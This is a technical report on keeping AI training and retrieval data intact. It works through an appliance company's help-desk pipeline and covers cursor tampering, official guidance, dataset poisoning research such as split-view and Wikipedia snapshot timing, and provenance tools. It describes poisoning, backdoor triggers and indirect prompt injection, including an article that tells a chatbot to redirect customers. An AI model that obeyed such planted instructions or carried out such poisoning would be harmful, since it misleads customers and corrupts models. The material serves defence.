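Redirection replaces the data with files the attacker chose. The attacker might put a different hash in a DVC pointer or change the Airflow connection that holds the help desk's address. If the attacker changed the connection, the pipeline would load articles from another server and might still label each one "source: help desk" because that is the connection's name. The lineage would then be complete but list the wrong source for those articles.

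An attacker can also block or reverse deletions. The company's own pipeline already misses deletions, but many pipelines receive them as messages in a Kafka stream. If an attacker moves the offset past the message that withdraws an article, its passages stay in the index. In Delta Lake, an attacker could write a new log entry that adds an old data file again. This would restore the file's rows, including any that the company had deleted because a customer or supplier demanded it.

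An attacker who can write to an orchestrator's database can also falsify its run history. If the load on 6 October failed, the attacker could mark it as successful, and a lineage tool that reads the database would include a step that never finished.

### Why the job still reports success

A job's status shows whether its code finished without an error. Finding nothing to load is usually not an error, because on some days nobody edits anything. Airflow's sample task requests rows newer than the cursor. If there are none, it returns immediately without changing the cursor, and Airflow records a normal finish.

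Checks within the pipeline often depend on the same cursor. After the three-day jump, a check that compares the number of articles received with the number loaded would pass each night because both would be zero. Comparing total article counts wouldn't reveal the gap either if staff had only edited existing articles, because the help desk and the index would both still hold 10,000. To find the gap, the company would have to compare something the cursor doesn't affect, such as each article's latest edit time in the help desk and in the index.

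The guarantees in the tools' documentation also depend on nobody having tampered with the state. Meltano describes Singer's guarantee as "at least once" delivery, meaning that records may arrive twice but none will go missing. The tap meets this guarantee by starting from its bookmark, so if someone has moved the bookmark forward, the tap can work correctly and still miss 120 changes.

### State that runs code when it loads

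JSON can hold only data, such as text, numbers and lists. An attacker who edits a JSON cursor may give the pipeline a wrong value but cannot add instructions for the pipeline to run. Singer, Fivetran and Airflow's dataset store use JSON-compatible values for their state.

Some other formats, such as Python's pickle, store program objects and rebuild them when a program loads the file. A pickle file contains the steps for rebuilding an object, which can include function calls. These calls run during loading, so checking the finished object is too late to stop them. If the company kept its cursor in a pickle file, an intruder who could change only that file could run code with all the permissions of the pipeline's service account.

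*Software and Data Integrity Failures* (2021), published by OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, lists this weakness as "Deserialization of Untrusted Data". In one of its hypothetical examples, a web application sends its users' saved state back and forth as Java objects, and an attacker who recognises the format can then run code on the server. OWASP counted 1,152 published vulnerabilities for the ten weaknesses in this category, but they cover software of every kind, so the total does not show how common the problem is in data pipelines.

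### Incidents and vulnerability reports

The effects of changing cursors, offsets and table metadata described here are inferred from how the tools work, not from investigations of attacks. A related kind of tampering was confirmed at SolarWinds, a software company. According to OWASP, attackers got past its secure build process, and the company then distributed a malicious update to more than 18,000 organisations over several months, affecting about 100 of them. The attackers changed software rather than pipeline state, but data pipelines also run on software that their operators install and update.

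*CVE-2026-41115* (Chen, 2026), a vulnerability report from June 2026, describes a moderate problem with permissions in Kafka 4.0.0 to 4.3.0. The documentation said that a program needed "Read" permission to request a description of a consumer group, but the software checked for "Describe" permission. An administrator who followed the documentation might therefore have given "Read" permission to users who should not have been able to join the group. If those users could also read the topic, they could commit offsets for it. Users with only "Describe" permission could also see sensitive information about the group. According to the report, the software behaved correctly, so the remedy was to correct the documentation and advise users to review their existing permissions. Installing a new version would not remove permissions that an administrator had already granted too widely.

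Airflow gives workflow authors a more direct route to pipeline state, which its developers treat as part of the design. These authors write each workflow, called a Dag, in Python. Apache Airflow stated in an earlier edition of its security documentation that Dag authors had full access to the metadata database. Airflow 3 narrowed this access by having the workers that run tasks communicate through an interface, without database credentials. However, two other components also run Dag authors' code, under the same operating-system user as processes that hold those credentials. Apache Airflow's *Airflow Security Model* acknowledges that a malicious author can obtain the credentials and gain full read and write access to the database, including every task record, connection and variable. The developers plan to close this route in future versions.

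Until then they do not class it as a vulnerability, because Airflow's security model treats Dag authors as trusted users. A search of vulnerability records may therefore miss this route, even though anyone who writes Dags for the company could use it to move the cursor.

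## What does official guidance recommend?

Government agencies in several countries have published detailed guidance on checking where AI data came from and whether anyone has altered it. They give little attention to how a pipeline records which data to load.

In May 2025, NSA, CISA, FBI, ASD's ACSC, NCSC-NZ and NCSC-UK published an information sheet for organisations that use AI systems in their daily work, including US defence contractors, federal civilian agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. It sets out ten best practices, including encryption and the secure erasure of old drives, and then discusses the data supply chain, poisoned data, and drift (change over time in the data a system receives).

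### A signed record of every change

The six agencies recommend a cryptographically signed provenance database that works as an append-only ledger, so that investigators can trace a malicious record to its source and no single person or system can alter the data undetected. They also recommend using hashes to detect changes in storage or transit. The original data should be digitally signed, and whoever revises it should sign each revision. The signature method should resist attack by future quantum computers, and the agencies cite two NIST standards from 2024 for this purpose.

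For article 4821, the company would keep the old version and add the corrected one as a new entry with the editor's signature. The pipeline's own changes would also need entries, because the agencies ask for a new entry, with the changes documented, whenever someone permanently updates a data element, such as by resizing or cropping an image. If the company applied this rule to text, and every article produced one training pair and three passages, 40 edits a night would add 200 entries (40 articles, 40 pairs and 120 passages), or 6,000 over thirty nights.

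Most of those signatures would come from the pipeline's service account, because a program makes the changes. The editor's signature is harder to obtain because editors work in the help-desk supplier's software. Unless that software lets each editor sign, the earliest signature the company can get is its own, made when the article arrives. The agencies ask for a signature at that point. They also say that before loading a dataset, an organisation should check as far as possible that it is free of malicious or inaccurate material, and should not store anything suspicious.

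The agencies also advise customers to consider requiring suppliers to certify formally that their systems are free from known compromised data. Because this covers only known problems, the help-desk supplier could truthfully certify its articles even if one contained a false warranty that it hadn't noticed. The agencies want more from curators, who assemble datasets for others to use. Curators should be able to certify, to the best of their ability, that a dataset contained no malicious or inaccurate material when they published it. This suits a dataset that doesn't change. If the help-desk supplier gave such a certificate on the night of 1 October, it would not cover the 160 or so edits made after that and by the night of 5 October.

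For data crawled from the open web, the agencies concede that there is no trusted curator and no original copy to hash. They suggest trusting an item only if it appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to poison many of them. However, Graf and colleagues studied an attacker who posts the same kind of message across a very large number of pages, which could create the appearance of agreement between websites. The agencies also say that an organisation without the resources to check crawled data should not use it until some kind of trust infrastructure exists.

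### The rule to stop training

The strictest instruction in the six agencies' sheet is that an organisation should verify the database's certificate each time it opens the database for a training run. If the check fails, the organisation should abort the training and audit the whole database to find out what changed.

The agencies do not define the check in detail. A certificate normally links a public key to its owner, so it helps to establish who signed the database. The company would also have to verify the signatures against the records to find out whether any record had changed. The rule applies only to training runs. The chatbot reads the retrieval index all day without a training run, so the company would need a separate rule for when to stop serving answers from the index.

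A company could follow all of this and still not notice that an intruder had moved the cursor three days ahead. The pipeline would never request the articles changed by the 120 edits from 6 to 8 October, so those edits would never reach the provenance database. The ledger protects only the entries that the pipeline writes. Every existing entry would have a valid signature, the certificate would pass, and training would start on old versions of the articles.

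Append-only storage also conflicts with deletion. The agencies recommend it "where feasible" and accept that an organisation may need to delete older material that is no longer relevant. If a manufacturer withdraws a dangerous descaling instruction, the company may want to keep proof that the instruction existed but prevent the chatbot and the next training job from reading it.

The agencies treat metadata as a separate risk. They use the term to mean information about the data's structure, purpose and method of collection, and they warn that an attacker who modifies it puts the AI system at risk. They recommend that organisations secure their metadata, check that it is complete and consistent before training, and fill gaps from reference data or trusted third parties. A cursor could count as metadata in a broad sense, but a completeness check would not detect the false cursor because all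 four fields of the state file would still hold valid values. A consistency check would need to compare "last_value" with the current time or with the newest article in the help desk to detect it.

### Advice that later experiments weaken

As one defence against poisoning, the six agencies recommend adding more clean training data. They say this makes training more robust when there are few poisoned examples, because the clean examples outnumber them and the model "forgets" them. The experiments that Souly and colleagues published later in 2025 are evidence against this for backdoors, whose success depended mainly on the number of poisoned documents. Clean examples did help when they directly contradicted the backdoor, but a company rarely knows which behaviour to contradict, so it should not rely on volume alone.

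The agencies also recommend anomaly detection, which looks for records that differ statistically from the rest, and cleaning the data before every training or fine-tuning run. A detector that scores each document separately might well catch one that ends in several hundred random tokens, but it is unlikely to catch a fluent, properly formatted article that misstates a warranty.

As a rule of thumb, the agencies suggest that gradual changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt, dramatic ones are more likely to be deliberate. In the company's case, this could mislead in both directions. The agencies list a change of units as a cause of drift, but if the help-desk supplier switched from years to months, warranty answers would change abruptly. An intruder who moved the cursor past four edits every day would make the index go out of date slowly. Investigators could use the rule to decide what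 to look at first, but they would still need records of who changed what.

### Quarantine, testing and questions for suppliers

In March 2026, agencies from eight countries issued NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, which covers the broader supply chain, including models, software, hardware and outside services. It pairs each risk with a question for customers to ask suppliers, such as how the supplier ensures that nobody has maliciously tampered with its training data. For data risks, it favours prevention over detection, partly because poisoning is hard to find in a large dataset, especially if someone altered the data at its source.

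NCSC-NZ recommends quarantining external data on a dedicated, isolated system. Automated tests then scan it for malicious content, poisoning and watermarks, and only data that passes moves to internal systems. In the company's pipeline, the 40 changed articles would wait in a separate store each night until the tests finished.

Quarantine creates a new problem because the cursor can move past rejected articles. Suppose two of the 40 articles fail the tests, and the pipeline loads the other 38 and moves its cursor to the newest timestamp. If it discards the two, it will not request them again unless someone edits them, even if a reviewer later finds that the tests were wrong. The company therefore has to keep the rejected articles, or at least a list of their numbers, and protect that list as part of the pipeline's state.

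NCSC-NZ warns that checking hashes and signatures "only verifies integrity against the source" and does not reveal changes made before publication. It describes lineage tracking and data provenance as stronger methods that are still being developed, and says they will show every change since a dataset's creation. The six agencies had told organisations to track provenance a year earlier. The two positions are consistent if one separates the company's own steps from its supplier's. The company can log what its pipeline does today, but a complete history of article 4821 depends on records that only the help-desk supplier and the manufacturers can keep.

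Poisoned data can also contain instructions. In indirect prompt injection, a model wrongly treats part of its data as a command. For example, a manufacturer's article might contain a sentence telling the chatbot to send customers to another website. A test that only compares warranty figures would pass that article, so the quarantine tests need to check for instructions as well as false facts.

NCSC-NZ suggests training several models on different datasets or subsets and comparing their outputs, since a model trained on compromised data may answer differently from the others. The company could fine-tune one model on articles by its own staff and another on articles by manufacturers. The comparison might reveal a consistently false warranty, but probably not a backdoor. NCSC-NZ acknowledges that the method is complex and may be impractical for lower-risk systems.

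The guidance recommends saving models in file formats that cannot run code when loaded, and says these formats rarely have significant disadvantages. Its advice is about models, but the same reasoning applies to a cursor kept in a pickle file.

NCSC-NZ also says that attackers are already poisoning AI training data, and cites joint reporting on AI data security as confirmation. The sheet by the six agencies explains how such attacks work and what some of them would cost, but it doesn't name any organisation that suffered one. The claim may be correct, but a company deciding how much to spend on these controls can't use it to estimate how often poisoning happens.

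### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable inventory of the components in a piece of software, including the components inside those components. NCSC-NZ tells organisations to require and maintain an SBOM and an equivalent inventory for AI systems, called an AIBOM. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* with 17 partner organisations on 29 July 2026. The document replaces a 2021 version and sets 17 data fields for an SBOM, ten of them new.

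One new field holds a hash of each component, and another holds the name of the algorithm that produced it. A third holds the digital signature of whoever compiled the list. The signature doesn't establish that the list is accurate or complete, and CISA's minimum elements don't cover those questions. CISA suggests that recipients who want to check can use tools that analyse the finished program and look for unlisted components.

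These fields help protect the software that moves the data. Before the nightly run, the company could check the loading library on its server against the hash in the SBOM. When a report such as CVE-2026-41115 appears, the company could search the SBOM for an affected version of Kafka. That search would not be enough in this case, because the remedy was to review permissions, and an SBOM does not list who holds them.

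Datasets fit less well in an SBOM. CISA defines the component hash as the hash of an executable file, and a collection of support articles is not executable. An SBOM may leave out files that contain no code, although it may include security-relevant ones such as configuration files. A company could try to list the state file as one of these, but CISA expects a new SBOM with each software version or update, and the cursor changes every night. The file's hash would be out of date after the next normal run. The SBOM is better suited to the script that reads the cursor and the settings that determine where the pipeline keeps it.

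The help desk is software as a service, meaning the supplier runs it and the company uses it over the internet. CISA notes that the supplier and the customer share responsibility for securing such software, and that it changes so often that exchanging a new SBOM each time could overwhelm both. CISA proposes that suppliers offer current snapshots through a programming interface.

One of its practices would be useful for datasets too. Anyone compiling an SBOM should state whether missing information is unknown or deliberately withheld. The company could make the same distinction in its provenance records for the support articles. If nobody knows who wrote an article, the company can investigate or leave the article out. If the help-desk supplier knows but won't disclose it, the company can raise the matter when it renews the contract.

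CISA says that AI systems may need further fields, such as the information in "model cards" and "data cards", which are short descriptions of a model or dataset. It does not add these fields itself, but refers readers to *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, which CISA and its partners in the Group of Seven (G7) released in May 2026. Any entry for the company's fine-tuning set would need to identify one exact version, because about 40 of the set's source articles change each night while its name and supplier stay the same.

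### Federal controls and the OWASP guides

NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls for US federal systems. Control SR-4 requires an organisation to document, monitor and maintain valid provenance for the systems, components and associated data it specifies. Control SI-7 requires the organisation to use tools that detect unauthorised changes to specified software, firmware and information, and to take specified actions when such changes are detected. Optional additions to SI-7 include checks at startup or at set intervals, automatic alerts and cryptographic protection.

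NIST also publishes baselines, which are starting sets of controls for systems where a failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. SI-7 is in the moderate and high baselines, but SR-4, the provenance control, is in none of them. A federal agency therefore applies SR-4 only if it chooses to add it, even for a high-impact system.

NIST is also developing a Cyber AI Profile, which applies its Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It released a preliminary draft in December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. The framework is voluntary for private companies, and a profile sets priorities among security outcomes without prescribing file formats or specific checks.

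OWASP, the software-security organisation, has published several guides. *GenAI Data Security Risks & Mitigations 2026* (2026) covers data at every stage, from training and fine-tuning sets to users' prompts and the model's outputs. It calls for AI-specific security tests, constant monitoring and validation from the start of development. According to OWASP's *AI Data Security*, the guide comes with a twelve-part playbook for putting it into practice, and the second part covers the classification, governance and lifecycle of data across AI pipelines.

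Guidance from a separate OWASP project is more relevant to the state file. OWASP's *3. Development-time threats* describes system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model, as assets that shape behaviour. It recommends keeping them under version control, restricting access, checking them at runtime against approved versions, and having different people write, review and deploy them. It also recommends integrity protection for the libraries and templates that AI agents use to make plans.

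A cursor shapes what a pipeline does much as a system prompt shapes what a model does, so restricted access and separate roles work for cursors too. Comparing the cursor with an approved version does not work, because the pipeline is supposed to change it every night, whereas a system prompt may stay the same for weeks. The company would instead have to check whether the right program wrote the new value and whether the value makes sense.

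### Which texts are binding

The advice from the six agencies, NCSC-NZ and OWASP is voluntary. NCSC-NZ leaves each organisation to set priorities through its own risk assessment. CISA states that its minimum elements create no new requirements, but notes that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. US federal agencies must apply controls from SP 800-53 to their information systems, starting from the baseline for each system's impact level.

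Article 10 of the EU AI Act has the most direct rule on datasets. It applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and covers the data they use for training, validation and testing. Their data management must cover how they collect the data, where it comes from and how they prepare it, including labelling, cleaning and updating. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete. Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to have measures against data poisoning where appropriate.

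These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. A chatbot that answers questions about kettle warranties would probably not count as high-risk.

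For most private companies, the closest thing to a binding rule will be a contract. NCSC-NZ recommends including security requirements and shared responsibilities in supplier agreements, and making sure suppliers report incidents when they discover them. The appliance company could require the help-desk supplier to sign each export, give notice before changing units and report any bulk change to timestamps.

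### Where pipeline state fits

The six agencies recommend securing the pipelines that collect data and train models to prevent attackers from tampering with datasets or model parameters. This is the closest they come to addressing pipeline state. Neither their recommendations nor NCSC-NZ's advice on data mentions cursors, offsets or checkpoints.

| Text | Dataset origin | Metadata | Pipeline state | Legal force |
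|---|---|---|---|---|
| The six agencies | Trace sources; sign data on arrival and at each revision | Secure it; check completeness and consistency | Not named; general advice to secure pipelines | Voluntary |
| NCSC-NZ | Use trusted sources; quarantine and test | Document how data was collected | Not named in the advice on data | Voluntary |
| CISA | Software producers only | Details and signature of the SBOM itself | No field; configuration files optional | No new requirements |
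| NIST SP 800-53, SR-4 and SI-7 | Provenance of whatever the organisation specifies | Can be specified | Can be specified | Applies to US federal agencies; SR-4 is in no baseline |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Collection process and origin | Preparation steps | Not named; datasets must be as complete as possible | High-risk systems, from December 2027 |

The NIST controls are the easiest to extend to pipeline state because the organisation fills in what they cover. A private company can adopt them too. For the nightly load, its version of SI-7 might read:

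```text
Information to check:   state file, dataset manifest, list of quarantined articles
When to check:          before each load and before each training run
If a check fails:       stop the run, keep a copy of the file, alert the data team
```

An auditor could test the company against these three lines, but they don't specify how a program can tell an unauthorised change from the one the pipeline makes every night.

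## How can a dataset's origin be checked when it arrives?

The maintainers of many large image datasets publish only a list of web addresses with a caption for each, and users download the images from the original websites. Storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage maintainers from distributing copies of the images. LAION-5B, for example, lists about five billion addresses, whose images take up several hundred terabytes. Users get whatever each website serves on the day they download the images, which may differ from what the maintainer saw.

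In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed how an outsider could exploit this difference in an attack they called split-view poisoning. They also described frontrunning poisoning, in which an attacker edits a public source such as Wikipedia shortly before someone copies it into a dataset.

### Buying addresses that a dataset lists

Split-view poisoning works because owners have to keep renewing their domain names. When an owner lets one lapse, anyone can buy it and serve new images at the old addresses. The buyer can't change the captions, which are in the published list.

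Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets from two data centres, in May and again in August 2022. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found no record, and then checked which expired domains were for sale. At July 2023 prices, someone could have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset for less than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, which lists 408 million images, that is about 40,000 images. Older datasets were more exposed, with expired domains hosting 6.48% of the images in PubFig, a set of celebrity faces from 2010, compared with 0.29% of those in LAION-2B-en from 2022. COYO-700M was already vulnerable when it was released because its maintainers had taken nearly a year to collect it. Someone could have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its images that day for $1,000.

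The attack affects only people who download the images after the attacker buys the domains. To count these downloads, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests. They counted a download only when a single internet address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on those domains and made few unrelated requests. Over six months they recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though they served only error pages. They also obtained security certificates for the domains, so an encrypted connection would not have revealed the change of owner.

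The team replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-and-text model on it. The model then gave a chosen picture the wrong label in 60% of cases. In a second test, the attack made a safety filter flag a chosen harmless picture as sexual or otherwise unsuitable more than 90% of the time. The captions of the replaced images had to suit the target, so an attacker couldn't use just any 1,000 images. The researchers picked suitable captions whose image domains would cost $1,000 in total, which is a better guide to the price of a working attack than the $60.

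They found no sign that anyone had done this. They checked whether the current images in Conceptual Captions 3M, a dataset of 3.3 million captioned images, still looked like the originals. Only one domain had changed both its images and its owner, and the new owner was serving advertisements.

### Edits timed to a snapshot

Wikipedia publishes a complete copy of its English articles on the 1st and 20th of each month, and many language models train on these copies. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but a false edit that is live when the copying program reaches the article stays in that copy permanently.

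The program goes through the articles in numerical order at a steady speed and takes nearly a day. An attacker can therefore predict when it will reach a particular article:

```text
expected time = start of this copy + (time reached last time - start of last copy)
```

If the last copy started at midnight and reached the article at 09:40, a copy that starts at 02:00 should reach it at about 11:40. The predictions were mostly correct to within 30 minutes. Carlini and colleagues added another 30 minutes because Wikipedia doesn't publish exactly when it copied each article. They found that about 32% of reversals took longer than an hour. After weighing the risk of editing too late against the risk of a quick reversal, they estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles. For other languages, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%.

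The researchers calculated these percentages from past edits, without changing anything on Wikipedia. They expect that blocks and editing limits would stop anyone from reaching such percentages across the whole site. An attacker interested in a single article could still keep trying.

The appliance company has the same weakness because its pipeline runs at 22:00 every night. Someone with a manufacturer's login could falsify a warranty at 21:58 and restore it at 22:05. Restoring it would update the article's timestamp, so the next night's run would load the correct text. Until then the chatbot would quote the false warranty, and a fine-tuning job that started that night would train a model on it.

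The proposed defences require the attacker to keep a false edit in place for longer. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order over 24 hours. Vandalism takes 2.5 hours on average to detect, so this would protect 1 − 2.5/24, or about 89.5%, of articles from a single malicious edit. It could instead hold each copy for a day and apply corrections from trusted moderators before release. The researchers estimate that moderators would then catch 90% of malicious edits, compared with 50% in a five-minute window. Wikimedia acknowledged the vulnerability, but the paper reports no change to its procedure. The company could also wait a day before loading an edit, but its chatbot's information would then always be at least a day old.

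### Hashes and harmless changes

Against split-view poisoning, Carlini and colleagues recommend a hash of each image:

```text
maintainer:  download the image, compute its SHA-256 hash,
             publish address + caption + hash
user:        download from the same address, compute the hash again
             same hash: keep the image      different hash: discard it
```

Someone who buys the domain can replace the image but not the hash in the maintainer's list. A downloader can detect the replacement only if the hash was computed from the image itself. LAION had earlier released hashes of the addresses and captions in LAION-5B, and these would still match after someone replaced an image.

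At first, only PubFig and FaceScrub, both face datasets, came with cryptographic hashes of the images. Few people used them. Among the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, only one could verify the hashes. After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six datasets added image hashes: Conceptual Captions 3M and 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added a verification option to img2dataset, the download tool that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged. But three datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper, including Falcon RefinedWeb, came without hashes.

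The check has a high cost because a website may resize or recompress an image for ordinary reasons, and the hash then no longer matches. The researchers had the original files from a 2018 download of Conceptual Captions 3M and compared them with a new download in 2023:

| Images | Number | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original download, 2018 | 3.3 million | 100% |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million | 88% |
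| Still online with a matching hash | 1.1 million | 33% |
| Still online but changed | 1.8 million | 55% |

A user who insisted on matching hashes would have discarded 62% of the images still available. The researchers did not inspect all 1.8 million changed images, so some may have been malicious, but their search for suspicious domains suggests that few were. The changes accumulated over five years, so a newer dataset should lose a smaller share.

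A perceptual hash, which stays the same if an image's appearance barely changes, would keep more of the images. COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes. However, an attacker can alter a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so the researchers do not consider this a meaningful defence.

For *Public Domain 12M* (2024), the maintainers avoid the problem by storing the images themselves. They can do this because they believe all the images are in the public domain. Most web images are under copyright, so most maintainers don't have this option.

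### The arrival check in order

Suppose a kettle manufacturer offers retailers a collection of questions and answers every quarter, and the company wants to add it to its fine-tuning set. The manufacturer supplies this manifest, with the hashes shortened here, and a signature in a separate file:

```json
{
  "dataset": "kettle-answers",
  "version": 12,
  "created": "2026-10-01T08:00:00Z",
  "source": "kettle-maker/support",
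  "files": [
    {"name": "warranty.jsonl",  "records": 420, "sha256": "5be0c1d7..."},
    {"name": "descaling.jsonl", "records": 180, "sha256": "e92a7f30..."}
  ]
}
```

The company should get the manifest by a separate route from the data. Some publishers offer only a plain hash, such as NIST's *SHA-256 hash file for nominal 3.5 mL injection scan 2*, which accompanies an archive of CT images. This is enough to detect a damaged download, but not tampering by an intruder who can replace both the data and the hash. The manufacturer could put the data files in cloud storage and the manifest on its website for retailers, so an attacker would have to break into both systems.

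Next, the company verifies the signature and the signer's identity. An attacker could sign a false manifest with their own key, so the company should agree with the manufacturer in advance on who will sign, and reject manifests signed by anyone else. An email address is weak proof of identity if its domain might lapse. Carlini and colleagues note that attackers have bought expired domains to take over those domains' email accounts.

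The company then computes the hash of each file before any program unpacks or converts it. It also has to check that the delivery contains exactly the files in the manifest. If an attacker added a third file, the two listed files would still match their hashes, and a pipeline that loaded the whole folder would load the extra file too.

To detect a rollback, the company also has to check the version and date. An old copy of LAION-5B, for example, would still match its old hashes, even though LAION has since replaced the dataset. At the end of 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory found 1,673 references to images of child abuse in it, according to heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*. LAION took the dataset offline and asked users to delete their copies. In August 2024, it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 2,236 links removed (LAION, 2024).

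An address doesn't identify a version either. The old address of LAION-2B-en on LAION's pages at Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, now leads to the dataset's cleaned replacement. The company should compare version 12 with the last version it accepted and with the manufacturer's announcement of the current version.

The declared source must also be on the company's list of allowed sources. Each entry should combine a dataset name, a signer and a source. Otherwise the kettle manufacturer could sign a collection of answers about another firm's toasters, and the collection would pass every earlier check. When the dataset is a list of web addresses, the company could also look up when each domain was last bought. If someone bought a domain after the maintainer compiled the list, that is a reason to leave out its images.

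None of these steps checks the content of the answers, so the company keeps the files in quarantine, as NCSC-NZ recommends, until they pass its tests for false facts and hidden instructions. If a file fails an earlier check, the company should also keep a copy in quarantine to find out whether a damaged download or an attack caused the failure.

Finally, the company records the result:

```text
2026-10-07 06:12   kettle-answers, version 12
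signer:   matches the contract        hashes:   2 of 2 match
version:  follows version 11          source:   allowed
content:  tests not yet run           status:   in quarantine
```

The record should include any check that the pipeline skipped. PubFig provides hashes for checking its images, but many users downloaded the dataset with a script that ignored them.

### Formats for signed evidence

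The manifest above uses an invented format. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, by Stokes, England and Kane at Microsoft, proposed a general one in 2021. Their system, VAMP, builds on earlier Microsoft work for authenticating news photographs and videos. The creator of a dataset computes hashes of the data and any labels, puts them in a manifest and signs it. Certificate authorities, the organisations that also certify websites, vouch for the signer's identity. The manifest can be stored inside the data file or beside it as a separate file, such as training.csv.man for training.csv.

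VAMP also records the manifest or its hash in a ledger, which provides evidence of publication order. A signature alone cannot provide this evidence because its date comes from the signer's own clock, which an attacker may have set.

Stokes and colleagues also had to account for training programs, which usually read a dataset in small batches and may check each batch as they read it. But developers often choose the batch size by experiment after the dataset is finished, so the manifest would need a separate set of hashes for every possible size. The team implemented VAMP as a web service but reported no timings of its own, and referred readers to a paper on the earlier media system.

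They also offered their requirements to the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards body for signed records about media files, called Content Credentials. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* cites their paper and extends these credentials to datasets and models. A dataset in a single file needs one credential. For a dataset of many files, a top-level credential lists each file's address and hash. Training files are usually plain text or binary data with no place for a credential, so the credential goes in a separate "sidecar" file.

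C2PA also recommends credentials for the training, test and evaluation parts of a dataset. An attacker who moved test questions into the training part would make the model look better than it is. The individual questions would be unchanged, but the hashes of both parts would no longer match their credentials.

Sigstore is a widely used system for signing software, and developers can also use it to sign models and datasets. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes its evidence as having three layers. The innermost is an in-toto statement, which lists files with their hashes and can include claims about how the files were made. An envelope around the statement holds the signature. The outer layer, the Sigstore bundle, adds a certificate chain or public key for verifying the signature. Signers prove their identity through OpenID Connect, which lets people log in to one service with an account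 from another. A transparency log records the identities and signatures, so signers can discover if someone else has used their name.

Several in-toto statements can form a chain from the original data to the model.

Croissant, a metadata format from the industry consortium MLCommons, is designed to describe a dataset's files, fields and licence in a form that training software can read, so that developers can load the data without writing a special program. The description can include a hash of each file, but it is unsigned by default, so anyone who can edit it can replace a hash. The publisher should therefore sign it with one of the other systems.

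| Format | What a successful check proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sigstore bundle | The named identity signed these hashes | Whether the company should trust that identity |
| Signed in-toto statement | The signer made these claims about exactly these files | Whether the claims are true |
| C2PA credential for a dataset | The files match the signer's list | Whether the files were already poisoned at signing |
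| Croissant description with hashes | The files match the description | Who wrote the description |

### Checking data as a model trains on it

After a dataset is checked on arrival, an intruder or an employee with access to the company's storage could still alter the files before the training run. Checking them again before each use would help but takes time. Gan and Ghodsi found that hashing GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. Their system, Sentry, does the hashing on the graphics processor (GPU) that trains or runs the model.

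Sentry's fastest method hashed whole models 11 to 269 times faster than the CPU did. The 269-fold gain was with a hash function called SHA3. On the same machine, the gain was at most 30-fold with SHA-256, which recent CPUs have special instructions for.

Datasets are harder to check because training programs shuffle the records, often mixing several providers' data in one batch. An ordinary hash of a file depends on the order of its contents. Sentry therefore uses lattice hashing, which computes a hash for each record and adds the hashes together, discarding whatever overflows. With two-digit hashes it works like this:

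```text
three records:                 37 + 85 + 52 = 174, keep 74
same records, shuffled:        52 + 37 + 85 = 174, keep 74
replace the 85 with a 16:      74 - 85 + 16 = 5
check by adding again:         37 + 16 + 52 = 105, keep 05
```

A real total is 64 bytes long and made up of 32 numbers, which the program adds separately. After a normal night, the company could update the total for its 10,000 articles by subtracting 40 old hashes and adding 40 new ones. Sentry keeps a separate running total for each data provider and, after the last batch, compares it with the total that the provider signed.

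Gan and Ghodsi tested this on CIFAR10, with 50,000 training images, and Hellaswag, with 40,000 training texts. With batches of 32, checking on an ordinary processor took up 41% of the data-processing time for the images and 76% for the texts. With Sentry, it took up 13% and 5%. Raising the number of providers from 1 to 128 increased the checking time by only 15%. But these datasets are small. The CIFAR10 training images, at 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, total about 154 megabytes. The results do not show how Sentry would perform on the hundreds of terabytes behind LAION-5B.

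Sentry hashes the decoded pixels of an image instead of the compressed file. The hash still matches if a website recompresses the image without changing any pixels, which would avoid some of the losses in Conceptual Captions. Resizing or ordinary JPEG recompression changes the pixels, so those images would still fail the check.

The totals are compared only after the last batch, when the model has already been trained on the data. If the check fails, the company would have to discard that model, so it shouldn't release one until the totals match. Sentry's total is also the same for any order of records, so it would not reveal an attack that C2PA warns about, in which an attacker poisons a model by changing the order of its training data. Gan and Ghodsi measured speed and memory use but did not test whether an attacker could find altered records whose hashes add up to the signed total.

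### Sources that change constantly or publish no signature

The help desk has no signed manifest for its articles, and a static one would be out of date within a day. The company can store a hash of each article and check the articles against the hashes every night, but a mismatch shows only that somebody has edited the text. Someone then has to decide whether the new version is acceptable.

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) measured this workload in a public registry of servers that provide tools to AI systems through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. The registry had 18,966 entries. Over the last 30 days of the measurement, an average of 38.7 descriptions a day stopped matching their stored hashes, or about 2 per 1,000 entries. The company's rate, 40 edits among 10,000 articles, is about twice as high.

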